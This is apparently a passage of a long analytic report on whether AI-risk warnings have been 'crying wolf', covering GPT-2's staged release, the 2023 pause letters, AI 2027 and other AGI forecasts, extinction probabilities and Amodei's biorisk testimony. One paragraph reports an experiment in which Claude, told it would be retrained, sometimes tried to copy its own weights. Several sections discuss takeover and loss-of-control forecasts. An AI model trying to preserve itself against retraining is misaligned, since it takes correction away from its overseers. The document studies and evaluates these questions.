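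Detecting such text was still hard. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had said in August that a useful detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Because people write most posts, a detector that wrongly flagged one human post in twenty would raise so many false alarms that the fakes would be hard to pick out.

OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no cases of anyone doing so. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and thought misuse would become more likely as models became more coherent. Other groups had also released larger models since August, so holding back the full GPT-2 would have offered little protection.

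OpenAI did well on the five questions. In August it said what might stop the final release, and in November it reported that it had seen nothing of the kind and went ahead. It still worried about more capable models, and nine uneventful months with GPT-2 were no reason to stop.

### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI's explanation never used the word "dangerous", but the day after the announcement the Independent ran the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, had been more careful. He told Wired, in a remark reprinted by the World Economic Forum (2019), that "it could be" that someone with malicious intent would be able to generate high-quality fake news. By November the Independent was putting the phrase in quotation marks, in the headline *AI deemed ‘too dangerous to release’ makes it out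 into the world* (Griffin, 2019), which did not identify who had made that judgment.

The headline presented a precaution that OpenAI had doubts about as a verdict on GPT-2. Nine months without serious harm makes that verdict look foolish, which is why critics still bring it up. But OpenAI contributed to the alarm. IEEE Spectrum called the media reaction overblown but said OpenAI's caution had prompted it, and noted that others objected to the company's self-promotion. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

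Five years later, Jack Clark, who had helped write the announcement and had since co-founded Anthropic, criticized it in *Import AI 375* (2024). He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly much later and with much better systems. In his account, the threats OpenAI had seen as "imminent and significant" were further off than it thought and, at least by 2024, mattered less. The most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money online.

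Clark also explained the mistake. He and his colleagues had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology, but few organizations have that much skill and money. Widespread misuse required products like ChatGPT that anyone could operate. Clark's team had compared synthetic news with real news, but had run no experiment to support the warning about impersonation. He suspected that withholding the model had provoked other researchers into building open copies, some of them to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimated that a model that cost perhaps $50,000 to train in 2019 would cost about $250 in 2024, which made controlling it hopeless in the long run.

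Clark's admission weakens the defense that OpenAI only said "could". The wording was careful, but by his account the people who wrote it expected serious misuse soon, and they were wrong about the timing and the scale. He then changed his policy views accordingly. By 2024 he was uneasy about proposals to license AI development, restrict open models or halt development worldwide, partly because governments seldom give back powers once they have them. He still supported government monitoring, which he had asked for in 2019. He gave up so much of his earlier position that it is hard to accuse him of moving the goalposts.

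In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power, an approach it said made sense if AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release and later led the company's policy research, objected. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he asked what part of the decision had rested on a belief in sudden AGI, and answered, "None of it". He feared that the new account would require anyone with a concern to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company would act.

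Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 announcement supports his account. OpenAI justified the delay by citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention AGI. The later version, this time from OpenAI itself, makes an ordinary precaution against misuse look like a failed prediction about superintelligence.

### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and three public warnings followed within about ten weeks. Critics often cite them as predictions that failed.

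The first was an open letter that month, whose signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It urged all AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, quotes its claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks". The signatories were warning of a possible danger and gave no date for a disaster, since the six months referred only to the length of the pause. Their concern was with systems more powerful than GPT-4, so GPT-4's harmlessness does not refute them.

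Labs trained stronger models instead of pausing, and the civilization-wide losses that the signatories feared did not follow in the next few years. Anyone who signed because they thought the next model would probably bring catastrophe should have lowered their estimate of that risk, but those who signed to buy time for safety research had not made that prediction. We can't tell from the letter which signatories had which reason.

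The letter's signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Bailey argues that this rule demands nearly perfect foresight, which people do not have. This is a better objection than a failed prediction because it applies to the rule itself and would have been just as good in March 2023.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement has almost no value as a forecast. It named no model, date or policy, so later events could not have shown it false and could hardly have shown it true. It is evidence that worry about extinction had spread well beyond the people who first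 raised it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did make a confident prediction of harm in an article for TIME, published a week after the pause letter. He thought a six-month pause was far too weak and wanted to shut all such work down, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. "If we actually do this, we are all going to die," he wrote. His prediction has no date and applies only if someone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under roughly present circumstances, so the absence of deaths from ChatGPT in 2023 doesn't count against it.

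Yudkowsky's defenders cannot argue that he was right to guard against an unlikely disaster, because he did not call it unlikely. His refusal to date the catastrophe is honest if he does not know when it will come, but it also lets him repeat the warning after every release without being proved wrong, and only human extinction would prove him right. Of the three texts, his comes closest to what the accusers describe. They can fairly complain that they cannot test his warning, but not that it has failed.

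### Models that anyone can download

Warnings about openly released models are easier to check. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy the model, run it privately and train away its safeguards, and the company can't take it back. If such a model can cause a catastrophe, the developer can't prevent one after release.

In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published a report that sorted models by the computation used to train them. The group wrote that models in the class starting at 10^23 operations could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, meaning if they pursued aims their makers did not intend. Developers of such models would have to accept outside audits and tight security, and commit to withdrawing any model they could not show to be "absolutely trustworthy". The research group Epoch AI estimates that Meta had already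 passed this threshold with Llama 2 70B, which it had released openly that summer.

Meta went further in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took a few hundred times as much computation as the minimum for the class. Other companies also published strong models. Huge numbers of people have since modified and run these systems, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to one. Whether open models help people build weapons has to be measured, but the record so far counts against the claim about existential risk for models at the lower end of the class.

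The Future Society had described a disaster as possible, without predicting one, and had proposed a rule. Its error was to set the rule's threshold so low that it covered models already available to the public.

A reply on social media alleged that StopAI, a protest group, once claimed on its website that every model above 10^23 operations risked a sudden takeoff and human extinction, demanded that developers delete them all, and later removed the passage. The risk advocate who passed on the allegation could not confirm it. If it is true, it's a much better example of crying wolf, and removing the claim without an explanation would also count against StopAI on the question of admitting a change.

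### An open call for failed predictions

The reply was part of a search for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. The risk advocate began the search in December 2024, the month of Kevin Roose's remark about crying wolf, and published the results the following January.

The writer first looked for such predictions in five examples of the crying-wolf charge, including Roose's, a Forbes opinion piece and two Twitter posts, and found none. Some cited calls for regulation instead, but proposing a rule for a class of models is not the same as predicting a disaster without it. One of the people accused was Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to twenty years, a forecast that could not be proved wrong before 2043. The writer also asked for examples on Twitter, where people mentioned The Future Society, StopAI, Yudkowsky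 and GPT-2. None met the standard, though the writer considered The Future Society's threshold a mistake that had made the crying-wolf charge more believable.

Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of the writer's followers already agreed with them. The people most likely to have saved a damaging quotation may never have heard of the request. The writer also judged the replies, by their own admission set a high bar, and thought superintelligence within ten years was more likely than not. The search therefore cannot show that no failed prediction exists, but it does show that the accusers, who had good reason to quote one, did not.

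A different kind of false alarm also met the standard. In one experiment, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that its makers would retrain it to behave badly, and it sometimes tried to copy itself elsewhere. A popular account that posts alarming memes about AI announced that Claude had been caught trying to steal its own weights (its parameters), without mentioning that the researchers had set up the situation. One of the researchers objected to this in a comment on the writer's post. Another commenter thought the account had quoted the researchers almost word for word and that any summary leaves things out.

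The critics of the account have the better case, because a reader who does not know about the setup will think the model acted spontaneously. The account contains no prediction, so a search for failed predictions would miss it, but it exaggerates the danger of an existing system and reduces trust in risk advocates just as a failed prediction does. The writer conceded that their definition might be too pedantic.

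They also said when they would accept the charge, which few people on either side do. If no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years at the most, they wrote, it will be fair to say that the safety community cried wolf. That deadline falls in 2035. They advised other risk advocates to stress their uncertainty in the meantime and to present strict proposals as insurance. One commenter replied that it is very hard to get urgent political action if people hedge everything they say. That may be right about politics, but leaving out the hedges also turns a possibility into a prediction by the time it reaches the public.

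### Trains, famine and the millennium bug

Some critics dismiss these warnings without examining the details, because people have always predicted that technology would ruin the world. Bailey gives four examples. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would die of famine in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct by 2000. In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell warned that oil production would peak around 2022 and that the consequences might include human extinction. Bailey concludes that we should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt".

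The argument holds only if people feared earlier technologies in the same way, they were wrong, and AI is a similar case.

The first premise is false for trains and electricity, Sarah Guo's examples. The risk advocate who ran the search found Victorian doctors worrying that railway travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers furious about deadly overhead wires, but no fear of an apocalypse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay with far less sympathy for such fears, reached the same conclusion about trains and electric light. It dates the first popular belief that technology would destroy civilization to the years after the First World War, when people reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive. Fears of nuclear war, overpopulation and resource depletion came later, so the premise holds for the twentieth century.

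As for the second premise, Ehrlich and Ripley gave dates and numbers, and many people lived to see them proved wrong. Russell's case is less clear, because he gave humanity a one-in-four chance of survival, and outcomes with those odds are common. He gave the actual outcome about a quarter of the probability that someone who put survival at 95% would have, so humanity's survival counts against him, but not overwhelmingly. The record of extinction forecasts also can't include a success, because nobody would be left to look back on one that came true.

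The millennium bug, or Y2K, is the standard example of a warning that looked silly because people acted on it. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Programmers worked on the problem for over a decade, governments spent billions, and little went wrong. Risk advocates can fairly cite this example only because engineers could test for the danger beforehand, by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired program. Without such a test, anyone whose predicted disaster failed to arrive could claim to have prevented it. Y2K also offers little reassurance about AI, because engineers understood how to repair the old programs, whereas nobody has an agreed method for making a superintelligent system safe.

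Risk advocates usually attack the third premise by pointing to expert support. When a man sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, claiming that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, physicists agreed that it was safe. AI has no such consensus, and some of its leading researchers are worried. This distinguishes AI from the collider, but not from failed forecasts made by experts. Ehrlich was a biologist, Campbell was a petroleum geologist and Ripley ran the Smithsonian. The risk advocate's survey of past panics concluded that none was even vaguely like AI. It covered trains, electricity, the collider, Y2K and nuclear power, but left out famine and mass extinction, the cases in which credentialed people made confident forecasts and were wrong.

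The history justifies some initial doubt about a confident expert who predicts the end of the world by a certain date. But it cannot show whether the expert's reasons are good, and Palladium acknowledges that the reasoning behind each prediction deserves a separate evaluation.

Bailey goes further and endorses the economist Robin Hanson's view that "now is not the time to regulate A.I.", because we learn to control a technology by trial and error and cannot design controls for failures we haven't seen. This argument depends on people being able to correct the first serious AI failure, as they can when a bridge or power line fails, and past scares alone cannot show that they could. Yudkowsky and others who fear a loss of control think they could not. GPT-2 could not have tested this, because the worst uses people feared for it were spam and fake news.

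## Forecast dates for advanced AI and catastrophe

OpenAI and the letter writers of 2023 mostly avoided dates. Others have published dates, some for many years, and their records are the best place to check the charge that predictions keep being postponed. A forecaster usually gives a median, the date by which they think the event has an even chance of having happened. If the median keeps moving later, critics suspect that the forecaster never meant it seriously.

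### How far an honest date can slide

A forecaster's date for AGI can move later without any change in her opinion, so a sliding date alone does not prove bad faith. If she always thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving in any given year, the chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is 0.9^*t*, which falls to one half when *t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6. In 2020 her median is therefore 2026. In 2025, if AGI has not arrived, the same calculation gives 2031.

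Years without AGI should still change a forecaster's estimate if she was unsure of the yearly chance. Suppose she began with even odds between a 20% chance each year and a 2% chance. Five years without AGI had a probability of 0.8^5, or 0.33, at the higher rate and 0.98^5, or 0.90, at the lower one. Her credence in the higher rate should now be 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.90), about 27%. Her estimated chance of AGI in the coming year drops from 11% to about 7%, and her median forecast for its arrival moves from roughly eight years away to roughly nineteen.

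An honest forecaster who started out uncertain should push back the predicted date by more than the time that has passed, unless other evidence points the other way. AI provides plenty of other evidence, since the systems improve every few months. But a person who still says the event is only the same few years away, after five years without it, needs to say what that evidence is.

The calculation applies only to claims that gave the predicted event some chance of happening in the years that have passed without it. Yudkowsky's warning in TIME was about what would happen if somebody built a superhuman AI, so years without one do not test it.

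### Yudkowsky, Hinton and Cotra

Yudkowsky once gave dates for his forecasts. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected them in a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum essay arguing that people deferred to Yudkowsky too much. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

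Defenders replied that Garfinkel had singled out Yudkowsky's failed predictions, that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote the oldest of them, and that he had disowned his early work long ago. His youth does not explain every item on the list. In 2008, at 29, he was still arguing that AI would probably leap ahead in one small project without needing much computation, but the leading systems since GPT-3 have needed enormous amounts.

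This is a poor record of forecasting, but the 2001 date does not fit the postponement charge. Yudkowsky was then hoping to build the AI himself, quickly, as a defense against nanotechnology. He reversed his conclusion about AI before the forecast date arrived, having decided that a superintelligence would not be kind by default. His nanotechnology forecast did wrongly predict catastrophe, but from a different technology.

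Eliezer Yudkowsky now mostly declines to name a year, apart from a bet on the end of the world that runs to 2030. His 2025 book with Nate Soares treats the outcome as easy to predict and the timing as hard. That position is coherent, since a doctor can be sure that a disease is fatal without knowing how long the patient has. But it means that he cannot cite a forecast date as a reason to act quickly.

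Geoffrey Hinton's forecast, by contrast, moved earlier. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more, but in May 2023 he put it at 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He attributed the change to what chatbots had turned out to be able to do, and he left Google as his forecast changed.

Ajeya Cotra has published the most methodical revisions of the three. In 2020, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, she used the human brain as a yardstick to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050. She predicted the growth in spending and the falling price of computation fairly well. But she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers learn to get the same result from less computation. She assumed about 30% a year,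 while later estimates for the leading systems are closer to 200%. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

She underestimated the pace of AI progress again in 2026. On 14 January she forecast how much time horizons would grow that year. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, the nonprofit where she now works, had measured a time horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate for the best model. She guessed this would reach 24 hours by December, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and that she now expected over 100 hours.

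That new figure may never be checked against a measurement. Cotra's criterion was a good one in January, but a month later METR's test was close to its limit. The test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the range around METR's estimate for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write enough harder tasks by the end of the year.

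### The year in the title

The sharpest form of the postponement charge concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which a fictional American company automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who had some standing as a forecaster because his 2021 blog post about the following five years had held up unusually well. His co-author Scott Alexander lists that post's misses in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten. American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the game Diplomacy both came more than a year earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the flood of AI propaganda he expected did not come.

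By the winter of 2025 Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors were giving later dates, and the Guardian ran the headline that a leading AI expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". Their organization, the AI Futures Project, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that reporters had confused the mode, which is the single most likely year, with the median. The median falls later than the mode if AGI could take far longer than expected but can't come much sooner than next year. In April 2025 the group's mode was 2027, while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Reporters had compared the old mode with the output of a new model. Some had also run that model with Lifland's assumptions and attributed the result to Kokotajlo.

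Alexander had subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so the authors had not invented this explanation afterwards. But they put one year in the title, and they added the note explaining the mode to their foreword only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the story's schedule had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but was no longer his median by publication.

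Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. These shifts of about two and a half and three and a half years were much longer than the nine months that had passed, so both men had changed their minds about the pace of progress. They said so and gave reasons, including corrections to their own model and a METR experiment in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

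The forecasters do well on the five questions. They stated criteria, revised their own dates, did so before 2027 arrived, published the whole series of revisions, and became less confident in an early date. The advice to prepare for AGI soon did not change. That is defensible for a slip from 2028 to 2030, but a critic can still fairly ask how late the median would have to be before the advice changed.

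The published series also combines forecasts of different events. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030, while his 2023 forecast was for automating 99% of fully remote jobs. The project presents both as AGI medians. The events are similar enough for the series to show the general direction of his forecasts, but not to support a claim that they moved a year earlier or later.

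### Marking their own work

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each number the scenario had given for that year, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. They grouped the scores by category, averaged the categories, and concluded that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

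Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The forecasters had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of their model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

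AI Futures Project reported 65% rather than the 75% average of the 15 individual predictions (the median was 84%) because seven of them were about computing power and it did not want those to dominate. Critics still found 65% too generous. Second Thoughts' discussion of the scenario includes a passage pointing out that the speed-up AI gives to software research, which drives the whole plot, was only 17% of what was predicted. The rest of the score came largely from benchmarks and data centers. One of the authors replied that revenue, a sign that customers find the systems useful, had since risen above the scenario's figure. In the comments on AI Futures Project's post, an author also explained that their starting estimate for early 2025 had been too high because METR's experiment with programmers was not yet out. In their view, this made the grade "arguably" too harsh.

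The 17% figure does more damage to the scenario, because its intelligence explosion depends on AI doing AI research. But people very rarely publish 15 checkable numbers about the future and then publish a failing mark on the most important one. A July 2026 note raised the overall figure to about 75% as more data came in.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

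### Earlier again in 2026

The forecast dates then reversed direction and moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave new median dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

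The forecasters had mostly good reasons for revising their dates. METR had improved its test, newer models had stayed on the faster trend since 2024, and the forecasters now thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. One reason was weaker. Kokotajlo had held that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of about three years, but he cut this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". He acknowledged the change and revised his date with it, so it is not a moved goalpost as this report defines one. Still, he made the criterion easier to meet because a machine did well, and a capability skeptic who made one harder for the same reason would be criticized. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether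 any finite one does, and they added revenue and programmers' speed-up as alternative measures.

The largest jump in the series came in November. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would rather keep than its whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before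 2028.

The forecasters estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They said something in the model was wrong and listed possible causes. Lifland moved his median date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of one report.

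METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence allowed several plausible readings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. He also thought that anyone paying attention to the labs should have updated months earlier.

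In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam also disputes the direction. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI, which is messier than automatically scored benchmark tasks. He reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart implies, and that the gap is widening. He does not blame the forecasters, because they were working before such data existed. His data do not cover Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

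Forecasts across the field swung in the same way. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on these subjects, described how forecast dates moved closer in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and then moved back later that year, to later than they had been at the start. These forecasters were not protecting a conclusion, since that would have meant moving the date in only one direction. But because their dates have shifted both ways within two years, any one of them is a shaky basis for a law.

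### Surveys and crowds

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked researchers who published at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. The date for the same chance was about 2060 in the 2022 survey of 738 researchers, and 2047 in the survey of 2,778 researchers a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

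The same survey gives reason to be cautious about this forecast. The 2023 respondents' combined median for when every *occupation* could be fully automated was 2116, which is 69 years later than their median for nearly the same question.

The Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system" moved from 2030 to 2033, which critics of the risk advocates complained about. It then moved slightly earlier, to October 2032 in the site's July 2026 question list. The same list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which does not have to assemble a complicated model car.

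The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who have outstanding records on ordinary forecasting questions. The panel's definition of AGI requires it to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which helps to explain why the panel's dates are so much later than Metaculus's. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

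| Forecaster | Event | Median, with the date of the forecast | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | AI surpassing humans | 2008–2010 as likeliest (2001); later no year | Withdrawn |
| Hinton | AI smarter than people | 30–50 years or more (before 2023); 5–20 years (2023) | Earlier |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050 (2020); 2040 (2022) | Earlier |
| Kokotajlo | AGI or a near equivalent | 2070 (2018); 2030 (late 2020); 2027 (2022); 2028 (April 2025); December 2030 (January 2026); about mid-2029 (April 2026) | Earlier, then later in 2025, then earlier |
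| Lifland | AGI | 2060 (2021); 2050 (2022); 2031 (April 2025); 2035 (January 2026); about mid-2033 (April 2026) | Earlier, then later in 2025, then earlier |
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 (2016); about 2060 (2022); 2047 (2023) | Earlier |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2030; 2033 within a year; October 2032 (July 2026) | Later, then slightly earlier |
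| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (2026) | 2026 figures only |

Since 2016, forecast dates have mostly moved earlier, though critics are right that they moved later in 2025.

### Can anyone score a chance of extinction?

Probabilities of extinction are harder to check than forecast dates for AGI, which eventually pass. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not use these probabilities. They reposted the essay in 2026 because the numbers were influencing policy more than ever and were, in their view, no more rigorous.

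They see three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a skeptic. The first is to look at similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no such class of events. Extinct animals and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about the chance that someone builds a superintelligence and loses control of it. The second is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers also have one for asteroids, but nobody has one for AI. The third is personal judgment, which a forecaster can persuade others to trust through a record of past forecasts.

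A forecaster's record doesn't help in judging their extinction forecasts because of how forecasts are scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If extinction does not occur, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. Averaged over a hundred questions, the difference is about 0.0001. A forecaster could therefore give a probability of extinction a hundred times too high and still rank near the top.

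Alexander had defended such numbers earlier in 2024, arguing that a probability states a belief more clearly than "a small chance", which can mean almost anything. He is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor object to a government imposing burdens, for instance on people who benefit from open models, on the basis of a number that nobody can explain. They do not object to people stating beliefs or to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

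A second reply is that a government that ignores the risk is also relying on an estimate, a very low one, and has no better reference class for it. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late, but they answer that governments have to prioritize, and do not prepare for alien invasions either. The disagreement is then about whether the case for AI risk is better than the case for alien invasion. To decide that, a legislator has to examine the arguments, and the percentage adds very little to them.

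It may also be possible to test how well forecasting skill carries over to unusual questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI forecasters that now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, which makes it easier to measure how much performance drops on stranger ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier ("if this party wins, what happens to the economy?"), the AI systems of the time did significantly worse. So far that favors Narayanan and Kapoor, since a conditional question about the economy is much less strange than one about human extinction.

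Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, both veterans of arguments over environmental doom, want to drop extinction as the standard and have analysts examine particular routes to catastrophe instead. They point to a 2025 RAND study that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of people. Examining particular routes would also make forecasts easier to score, because analysts could check whether each step along a route happened by its predicted date.

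### When the warnings come due

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, caused the alarm of September 2026 when he resigned from Anthropic. According to Prospect, he wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That means the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades. Because he wrote "could", humanity's survival past that date would weaken the claim but not disprove it. But he was also describing what his colleagues believe, and someone could check that now with an anonymous survey.

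Evan Hubinger puts the chance of catastrophe within a decade, by September 2036, above 10%. If he means exactly 10%, survival until then would be only weak evidence against his estimate, because he gives it a 90% chance. A reader who starts with even odds between Hubinger and someone who puts the risk at zero should still give Hubinger 47% if no catastrophe occurs. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", but in December 2024 he had put the chance at 10 to 20% over thirty years. A steady 10% per decade comes to 27% over thirty years, so Hinton has become more worried unless he thinks the danger is concentrated in the near future.

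Several other forecasts have much earlier dates. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated that prediction in testable terms and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

The AI Futures authors forecast a superhuman researcher by 31 December 2027. Their exception for a deliberate slowdown is reasonable, but several companies have already endorsed one, so the authors need to settle what would count before the year ends. Lifland wrote in November 2026 that he was "very worried" that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, spoke of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Both periods end in November 2027. Neither man said a takeover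 was certain, so they would not be strictly refuted if none had happened by then. But a year without one would weaken their warnings much more than Hubinger's, because their periods are so short. If they then predict the same for another twelve months, they should explain to readers what they got wrong.

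## Biological and cyber risk: warnings against measurements

Researchers can measure whether a chatbot helps people do dangerous laboratory work or break into computers, but nobody can yet run an experiment on an AI takeover. Uplift is the researchers' term for how much an AI system raises a person's success at a harmful task compared with other tools, such as a search engine.

The best-known dated warning came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, at a Senate hearing in July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people use biology to cause harm. Some steps require expertise that people cannot get from Google or textbooks, and the models of the time could supply it only "incompletely and unreliably". Without guardrails from developers and governments, he saw a "substantial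 risk" that two to three more years of progress would let AI fill in all the missing pieces. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

His prediction covered July 2025 to July 2026. People who argue about whether he was right tend to confuse three events. A company takes a precaution when it adds safeguards because a model might be dangerous. A model crosses a threshold when it can do the dangerous thing. Harm occurs when somebody uses it to hurt people. Any of these can happen without the others, since a company can put safeguards on a harmless model, and a dangerous model may never reach anyone who wants to misuse it.

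Amodei's warning was about the second result. He named an ability, gave it a substantial chance of emerging, and said the danger depended on missing guardrails. He did not predict an attack by 2026, so the absence of one does not refute him, and a company's decision to add safeguards does not prove him right. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him warning of "many more actors" able to carry out such attacks, but omits the condition about guardrails.

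His warning was also weak as a criterion because he did not say what test would show that AI had filled in the missing pieces.

### What the 2023 models could do

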